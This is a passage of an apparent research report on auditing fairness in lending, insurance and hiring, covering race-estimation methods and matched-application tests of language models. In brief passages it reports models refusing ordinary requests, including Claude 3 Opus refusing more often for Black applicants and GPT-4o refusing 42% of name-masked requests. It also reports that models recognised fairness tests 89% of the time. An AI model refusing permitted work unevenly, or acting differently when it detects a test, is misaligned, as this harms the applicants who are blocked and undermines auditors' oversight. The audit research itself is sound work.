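Every applicant the lender approves is under the cut-off, with a risk of 7.7% in group A and 18.2% in group B. The average loan earns about 62 in group A and 9 in group B. If the lender equalised approval rates by approving rejected applicants from group B at random, it would lose about 312 on each extra loan.

On this view, repayment differs between the groups because Group A has more applicants far below the cut-off, not because the standards are unequal. Economists call this inframarginality, meaning that averages over all approved people can differ even when borderline applicants face the same standard.

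Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the paper, use diabetes screening as an example. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would need a cut-off of about 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at real risk would then miss a test, and some white Americans would have an unnecessary one. They also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single cut-off violates statistical parity and gives unequal false positive rates. They argue that the spirit of their criticism also applies when the constraints only have to be met approximately.

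The argument is persuasive when the risk estimates are good and the person affected shares the decision-maker's interests, as a patient usually does. It is weaker for loans, and the fairness of a single cut-off also depends on the information behind it. If each default cost the invented lender 567 instead of 400, its cut-off would be 15%. Using the same two scores for each group, it would approve 780 people from group A and nobody from group B, rejecting 540 people in group B whom it used to approve and who would have repaid.

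Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue against relying on calibration. A bank that wanted to exclude Black applicants could estimate risk from zip code alone. If Black and white residents of the same zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse reliable borrowers in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend using all the available information, but a lender may have little information about applicants with thin credit files. In that case, a single cut-off turned away far more of the excellent applicants in the group with noisier scores.

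The most accurate estimate may also require race or sex as an input, which US lenders generally cannot use. Using a single cut-off is justified only if mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that they are not always, and that different lending standards for different groups might, for example, improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

### Base rates that reflect past discrimination

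The identity and the theorem take base rates as given, but critics object that these rates may result from discrimination. Samad and colleagues note that fairness measures compare groups without necessarily accounting for bias in the data, and that exclusionary laws and policies shaped access to credit for generations. The objection applies both when the recorded base rates are wrong and when they are right but have an unjust cause.

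Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in each group would default, but the records for group B also list 200 reliable people as defaulters, perhaps because of disputed phone bills. The recorded default rates are then 20% and 40%, as for the invented lender. A score that predicts 20% for everyone in group A and 40% for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated against these records, so an auditor who checks calibration with them finds nothing wrong, even though the true risk is 20% in both groups. If the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, it approves everyone in group A and no one in group B.

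A test of equalised odds would catch this lender, but not the employer in the earlier example whose model copied its managers' biased shortlists. In both cases the measures appear to conflict because the labels are wrong. With correct labels, the base rates would be equal and the theorem would not rule out meeting every measure.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They think lending is largely free of them because a missed payment is exactly what the lender wants to predict. That argument is reasonable for a bank's records of the loans it made, but less convincing for the phone and utility debts in credit reports.

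Equalizing the recorded base rates does not reliably remove disparity. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

If the recorded gap is real, changing the measure does not change who can repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that past discrimination is a cause of such gaps, but that it is misleading to call a model unfair for measuring them accurately. Lenders and governments still have to decide what to do about the gaps. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Hu and Chen's theoretical model of hiring, in which separate cut-offs encourage an under-represented group to invest in education and training until the cut-offs no longer need to differ. A similar policy in lending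 would be riskier for the people it was meant to help, because those who could not repay would be left with the debt and a worse credit record.

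## Estimating race when it is not recorded

Most US insurers, and most US lenders outside the mortgage market, have no record of their customers' race. Auditors often estimate it from names and addresses, and errors in the estimates can make the measured gap between racial groups too small or too large.

### Who records race

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but also harder for anyone to check whether it has. One exception, listed in the examiners' manual in the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, is for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that when a lender does ask, applicants must be free not to answer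 and the answer must not affect the decision.

Mortgages are an exception because the law requires lenders to ask applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *ECOA Regulation B Final Rule* (2017) describes two such requirements, one in Regulation B and one under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Researchers therefore often use mortgage records to test methods of estimating race, comparing the estimates with what applicants reported.

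Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that insurers also face legal restrictions, and that customers are reluctant to answer and worry about how the insurer would use the information. In July 2024, New York's insurance regulator encouraged insurers to test their prices for disparities. It said that it did not expect them to collect more data on protected attributes for this, and that they could infer a customer's group with accepted statistical methods. Colorado's draft test for life insurers specifies which method to use.

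### From a name and address to a probability

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed. It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g. The result is the probability that a person with that surname and address belongs to race r.

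Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black people in the country but only 1 of every 100,000 white people:

| | Share of people with the surname | Living in the area, per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 77% |
| White | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 15% |
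| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 8% |

If the figures for Black and white residents were swapped, the probability that the applicant is Black would be only 22%. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the area, not the area's racial make-up. The surname figures already reflect each group's size, so using the make-up would count it twice.

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. If 3 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 people in every other group have the applicant's first name, the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 77% to 91%.

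Both methods assume that names and places are independent among people of the same race. This fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other, or when a racial category is very broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian American called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Census data also go out of date, undercount minorities and describe the general population, which may differ from the people who apply for a car loan.

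The estimates are still fairly accurate. McCartan and colleagues compared them with the race that North Carolina voters had reported. The most likely race was correct for 76% of voters when the estimates used only the county, and for 80% when they used the census block, the smallest census area.

### How errors change a measured gap

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to put each person in the most likely group. Suppose that everyone is Black or white, and that an insurer charges Black customers $1,100 on average and white customers $1,000. Of the people whom the auditor classes as Black, 70% are Black. Of those classed as white, 5% are Black. The average prices in the two estimated groups are

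classed as Black: 0.70 × 1,100 + 0.30 × 1,000 = $1,070

classed as white: 0.05 × 1,100 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $1,005

The true gap of $100 appears as $65 because each estimated group contains people from the other. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares, here 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

This calculation assumes that misclassified people pay the same on average as other people of their own race. That is often wrong, because the address that causes the misclassification may also affect the price or the decision. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group A and 30% for group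 B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods classes everyone in the high-income one as group A and everyone in the other as group B. The auditor measures approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. If the classification errors had been unrelated to approval, the gap would have shrunk to 16 points. It grows instead because the members of group B who get loans are exactly the ones the auditor mistakes for group A.

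### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues found both effects in data on 1,851,858 registered voters with driving licences in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. The state's voter file contains names and self-reported race. The researchers assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. All the premiums were for drivers with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers used BIFSG to put each voter in the most likely racial group.

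About 81% of the labels were correct. Of the voters classed as Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, and 10.7% of those classed as white had also reported being Black. By the formula in the $65 example, the measured Black–white gap would therefore be about 63% of the true gap. To isolate the effect of these errors, Xin and colleagues replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race and compared the estimated groups. Finally, they repeated the comparison using the actual premiums.

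| Premium above that of white voters, dollars a month | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |

Mixing alone cut the Black–white gap by about a third, as expected, but an auditor would have measured a Black–white gap that was 29% too large, and Hispanic and Asian gaps that were too small. After adjusting for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the ZIP code, the Black–white gap was still larger with estimated race (2.272) than with reported race (1.736).

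The errors varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live, so a white person in a mainly Black ZIP code is more likely to be classed as Black. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number predicted by the overall proportions, the error in the count of Black voters grew by about 22. The error that this pattern did not explain was also correlated with premiums.

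The data probably exaggerate the link between errors and prices, because every voter's premium is an average for the ZIP code that BIFSG also uses to estimate race. An insurer's real prices also depend on driving records and other personal details.

### Weights instead of labels

Instead of assigning each person a single race, an auditor can use the probabilities as weights. Someone with a 77% chance of being Black counts as 0.77 of a person in the Black average and 0.15 in the white average. In the two-neighbourhood example, weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points because the lender treats everyone in the same neighbourhood alike.

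Weighting fails when race matters within neighbourhoods. Suppose the lender instead approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the other:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Labels | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Weights | 60.8% | 39.2% | 21.6 |

Labels overstate the gap, while weights understate it because neighbours from different groups get the same probabilities, which hides the difference in how the lender treats them. If the lender had favoured group B within each neighbourhood, weighting would have overstated the gap.

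Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated race from the census tract alone, since the public records contain no names. Labels overstated the differences in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them.

The result with labels also depended on the threshold, the probability above which the auditor assigns a label. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63% and generally made the overstatement worse. The low threshold did well here because two errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so a low threshold is not reliably better.

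Weighting can work well for auditing an automated decision. The model gives people with the same inputs the same decision whatever their race, so the bias disappears if the race estimate takes account of every input. For a credit model, the auditor would need to know how race varies with income, credit history and all the other inputs together, which census tables do not show.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

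McCartan and colleagues developed a correction called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It allows race to affect the outcome within a neighbourhood, but assumes that surnames do not affect it among people of the same race and neighbourhood. Under this assumption, a white applicant called Smith has the same chance of a loan as a white neighbour called Thomas.

Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 80% of people with one surname are Black and the lender approves 54% of them. Of people with another surname, 20% are Black and the lender approves 66%. Everyone else is white. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and white applicants,

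0.8b + 0.2w = 0.54

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.66

The solution is b = 0.50 and w = 0.70, a gap of 20 points. If the surnames were equally common, weighting would give a gap of only 7.2 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so BIRDiE estimates the rates that best fit all of them.

To test the method, McCartan and colleagues took a random sample of one million North Carolina voters and compared the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. The estimates were 24.1 points using weights, 32.5 using labels and 48.5 using the best version of BIRDiE. Labels understated this gap but had overstated the gaps in mortgage approvals, so an auditor cannot assume that errors from labels always go in the same direction.

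BIRDiE's assumption fails if a lender or employer discriminates based on surnames themselves. It can also fail when surnames indicate differences within a racial category, such as country of origin. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into narrower ethnic groups and checking whether the result changes. The method can also compare people with the same creditworthiness, but the assumption must then hold for creditworthiness too.

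### What the data can establish without assumptions

An auditor can also calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data. In the last two-neighbourhood example, the lender approved 77 people in the high-income neighbourhood. Only 70 people there belong to group A, so at least 7 of the approvals, and at most 30, went to group B. In the low-income neighbourhood, all 23 approvals could have gone to either group. Group B therefore received between 7 and 53 of the 100 approvals, and group A received the rest. Each group had 100 applicants, so the gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of group A to 6 points in favour of group B.

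In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved that proxies generally cannot determine the exact gap between racial groups, and showed how to calculate the narrowest possible bounds on it. They calculated these bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The bounds always contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide and never ruled out a gap of zero.

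County and income are weak proxies, and the records had no surnames, so the study does not show how wide the bounds would be with BISG. Extra assumptions can also narrow the bounds. When Kallus and colleagues assumed that people with similar incomes had similar patterns of race and approval, the bounds from income indicated that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate, but the size of any gap remained unclear.

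### The Ally case

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing, as part of a $98 million settlement. The CFPB used BISG to estimate borrowers' race, since car lenders do not record it. Related cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

Critics objected that estimates of race were too unreliable to justify such large payments. A 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, tested BISG on mortgages and found that it tended to overstate disparities. In 2015, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the bureau's work "junk science" in the title of a report.

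Later research partly supports this criticism, because BISG can overstate a gap. But Xin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of loan approvals in which Greenwald and colleagues used images to determine borrowers' race and found that BISG understated the disparities. The errors in mortgage data do not establish whether BISG overstated or understated the gap in Ally's prices, and nobody can calculate the true gap without records of its borrowers' race. The evidence is a good reason to doubt the precise size of the estimated harm, but it does not show that there was no harm.

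Under the CFPB's *ECOA narrative and procedures* (2026), the bureau's examiners no longer follow the federal procedures for finding disparate impact.

### The European exception for sensitive data

The European Union tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health. Its AI Act originally made an exception for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, if they needed such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit model can now rely on it too. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

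The exception is now in Article 4a, whose full wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A firm may process the data only "exceptionally" and where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The firm limits re-use of the data and applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
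- Only authorised people have access, and the firm documents it.
- No other party receives or has access to the data.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The extension allows deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. The ban on access by other parties may also make it hard for an insurer that already holds such data to use the kind of trusted third party that Zhang and colleagues propose.

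Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, as National Law Review reported. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. Firms still have to obtain the data, and Article 4a does not require customers to disclose their race.

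## Testing with matched applications that differ only in group

In a matched-application test, an auditor writes an application, copies it and changes only a signal of group, usually the name. The same decision-maker then judges both versions. Since nothing else differs, any consistent difference in the answers is a response to the signal. The test needs no record or estimate of anyone's race, because the auditor chooses which group each application appears to come from. Field experiments on human employers use this design, and an auditor can repeat it on software thousands of times at little cost.

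In most matched pairs, both applications get the same answer. The evidence of bias comes from the pairs that get different answers, if one group gets the better answer more often.

### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues ran the test on 14 language models from eight developers. They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.

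The model, in the role of hiring manager, received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone screen. The prompt described the job only by company, title, location and date. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero and switched off the reasoning that GPT-5 models can do before they answer.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the Black-named candidate in the other 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

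(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether such an uneven split could be chance. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. With b and c for the two counts,

McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6

The usual significance threshold is again 3.84, so 185.6 is overwhelming evidence that the names affected callbacks. An ordinary chi-squared test on the two callback rates, which ignores the pairing, would give only about 65 because differences between jobs and between profiles would add noise.

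The table shows all the models. Positive gaps favour white or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names.

| Model | Callback rate | Pairs with different answers by race | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1,396 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 2,282 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 908 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 3,643 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
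| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 975 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 895 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 1,942 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 2,803 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 2,219 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 1,667 | −0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 1,335 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 1,775 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 547 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
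| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,406 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, seven clearly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. The race gaps for Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3, GPT-oss and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance, and those for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Nine of the 12 newer models clearly favoured women.

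After a model learns from text, developers train it further to adjust its behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest that this further training at first overcorrected the bias in the text and later became more neutral. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model from 2023.

The race gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. Even Llama 3.1 8B, with the widest gap, has an adverse impact ratio of about 0.93. The gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku is more serious, with a ratio of about 0.8, because the model advanced so few people.

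A model can respond to names even when the average gap is small. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 12% of pairs, but the changes nearly cancelled out, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 the Black name. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer identical requests differently even at a temperature of zero. An auditor can measure this noise by also sending pairs of identical applications.

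The results come from general-purpose models that gave one-word answers about entry-level jobs and were given little information about each job beyond its title. Commercial screening products, such as the Workday software at issue in a US lawsuit, may behave differently because vendors add their own instructions, rules and training.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking system, similar to those in use, that scores how closely a résumé matches a job description. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup in India. With 100 candidates and five jobs, adding signals of traits such as sex, age or disability changed the scores and shortlists by no more than the limits the researchers set. Some results on the stability and quality of the rankings were borderline, including one for the unaltered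 résumés. The study demonstrated the method on invented candidates, so it provides little evidence of how such systems treat real ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Earlier tests found biases in several directions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the best known. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three models for matching résumés to jobs favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) had a language model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men.

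Some of the disagreement comes from what auditors ask the models to do. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model gave estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women in Gao and colleagues' callback test, estimated salaries $899 higher for men when acting as a recruiter.

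The signals also differed. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns and titles as well as names, and described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model acted as a recruiter, but in only one when it acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer would see both kinds of difference in real résumés, but only the effect of the name, title and pronoun is a response to gender alone.

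*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a much larger comparison of signals by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts. The effects of different signals of the same group on the models' answers only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. Names can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship, so a model's response to a name may reflect those rather than race.

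In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, although the difference for Llama 3.3 could be due to chance.

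Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields such as medicine, law and education. They found little or no bias from names that signalled race or ethnicity, or from Indian surnames associated with protected castes. The form of the question affected the results more than the names did. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

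Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap. However, when a privacy filter replaced the name with a marker, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests.

Adding realistic detail can also reveal bias that a simple prompt does not. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the job and employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest race gap Gao and colleagues found with their short prompt.

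### Order effects and recognisable tests

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, consumer credit applicants and emergency patients. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was about 0.2 percentage points. Hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names on the five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant after the correction.

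Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of the group suggested by the applicant's name was 0.049. The difference between these figures could be due to chance. If an auditor always listed white candidates first, the order effect would look like racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

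The models also recognised obvious tests. They ranked all four applications equally every time when only the name differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The equal rankings did not necessarily conceal a preference, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

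To disguise the test, the researchers had the models rank applicants with different qualifications together. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of qualification. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no clear preference by race.

To check whether this method could detect a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added known gaps to some of the medical rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.05 or 0.10. They could therefore have missed small biases in the rankings for credit and medicine. The tests also used short prompts, mostly without reasoning, and only 12 basic applications in each field.

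Differences in application quality can look like bias when the names being compared are not on the same applications. In one of the researchers' extra checks, which used reworded instructions, the models rated Black names 0.32 points lower, mostly because those names happened to be on weaker applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Whether models choose the better candidate

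A model could treat every name alike and still choose candidates badly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés with a known right answer. For each of 186 job advertisements, the researchers generated a résumé that met the requirements. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

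Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 was right in 83% of pairs written by one AI model and 90% of those written by another. Llama 3.3 70B was right in 44% and 50%, respectively. Most models' errors were mainly refusals to choose. On real résumés from Reddit, the models were about 9 percentage points less accurate on average.

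Another test used equally qualified candidates from different groups. When the models had to choose, they generally picked white men least often, although GPT-5 picked all groups at nearly equal rates. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group about equally.

This suggests that these models used group mainly to break ties. Every pair in a matched-application test is a tie, so the measured gap could be larger than the gap among real applicants, who usually differ in other ways. But Castleman and colleagues point out that when a huge number of people apply for a job, many may be so closely matched that small preferences decide who advances.

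### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Employers often leave the final decision to a person. Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased recommendations influence these reviewers. Without AI, people chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

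The 90% is the highest figure, but the experiment shows that human review does not reliably remove a model's bias. A reviewer who sees only the model's shortlist also cannot reconsider the people it left out.

### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, applied the method to loans. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, with the applicant labelled Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge. The prompt also gave details such as income, debt and property value.

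In further tests, they replaced the racial label with a name, or with the city in the applicant's state that had the largest or smallest share of Black residents. They also repeated the original test with an instruction to "use no bias".

| Signal of race | Approval gap against Black applicants (percentage points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
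| Race stated, low credit score (about 654) | 13.3 | 0.47 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Race stated, with instruction to use no bias | About 0 | 0.14 |

When the prompt stated the applicant's race, being Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as having a credit score 120 points lower. The smaller gaps for names are more relevant to lenders, which would not normally give a model the applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use general-purpose models directly for underwriting, but the models may receive customers' names and addresses in other work such as customer service.

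All eight models tested in April 2024 recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants when the prompt stated race. Approval gaps varied more, partly because one model approved everybody. Another, Claude 3 Opus, answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Refusals can delay or block an application, so auditors should include them in the results.

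A reminder to comply with fair lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by 30%. The instruction to use no bias worked much better in this experiment than the similar instruction did in the Japanese study, so the success of one wording in one experiment is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. The models in this experiment were much older than those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested on consumer credit, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gaps by name.

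### Italian car insurance

An auditor can also test the prices that customers see. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, requested quotes for 2,160 driver profiles on a popular comparison website and collected nearly 20,000 from nine companies. The profiles combined different values of gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, annual mileage and claims history.

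In extreme cases, insurers quoted a driver born in Laos up to €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so most insurers could not have had enough claims from people born there to estimate their risk. Fabris and colleagues think the prices probably reflected subjective choices, perhaps unintended ones. They also found that birthplace and gender affected quotes on one insurer's own website.

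The European Union already banned sex-based premiums, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator had asked companies to stop using country of birth. One insurer had earlier defended the practice by saying that birthplace stood in for where a driver got their licence, which a company could ask about directly.

In *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit with 7,680 requests in January 2024. They also sent pairs of identical requests to see how much prices changed for reasons other than the driver's details. The table compares the cheapest quote for each driver.

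| Comparison | Pairs within €5 | Median difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests | 98% | €0 | €7 |
| Woman compared with man | 89% | €0 | €4 |
| Born in Rome compared with Milan | 25% | €8 | €7 |
| Born in Naples compared with Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 |
| Born in China compared with Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco compared with Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 |

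Identical requests nearly always got the same price, so random changes cannot explain the differences by birthplace. The result for gender is less clear. When Rondina and colleagues averaged each driver's five cheapest quotes, the median difference between men and women was still zero, but 22% of pairs differed by more than €5. Gender therefore seems to have affected some quotes, with women quoted more than men in some cases and less in others.

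Both audits also found that some drivers received fewer quotes than others, which gives them less choice and can hide a refusal to serve them. Fabris and colleagues found this mainly for drivers with riskier profiles.

### What matched applications miss

A model always passes this test if the detail that signals the applicant's group isn't one of its inputs. For example, if a bank's scorecard has no input for names, changing the name cannot change the score, even if other inputs are strong proxies for race.

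Matching also removes the differences through which a neutral rule can harm a group. Suppose that a hiring model advances 60% of applicants with unbroken work histories and 10% of those with a gap. If 10% of men and 40% of women have a gap, the model advances

men: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

women: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The adverse impact ratio is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. But in a matched-application test, the man and the woman in each pair have the same work history, so the measured gap is zero. The test also misses disparities that arise from schooling, address or anything else the auditor holds constant. A matched-application test can therefore detect disparate treatment but cannot rule out disparate impact.

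For *Pricing risk* (2024), Byrne collected nearly 40,000 Irish car insurance quotes from ten insurers for drivers in 20 places. Within the same place, changing the driver's name made no significant difference to the price, and men and women were quoted the same price. But average quotes were higher in places where a large share of the population belonged to ethnic minorities. A 2022 study by Citizens Advice, a British charity, had found the same pattern in the United Kingdom.

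The places with higher prices also tended to have more crime, deprivation and fatal road accidents, so the audit does not show whether ethnicity influenced the prices or whether the prices matched the risk. An auditor would need claims records to find out.

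## Testing lending decisions with loan records

A matched-application test shows how a lender responds to a name, but not whether its decisions about real applicants reflect their ability to repay. Auditors examine that using records of actual applications and loans. They can compare demographic groups' risk-adjusted denial rates, their default rates, or the profit the lender earned on loans to each group.

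### Denial rates without credit scores

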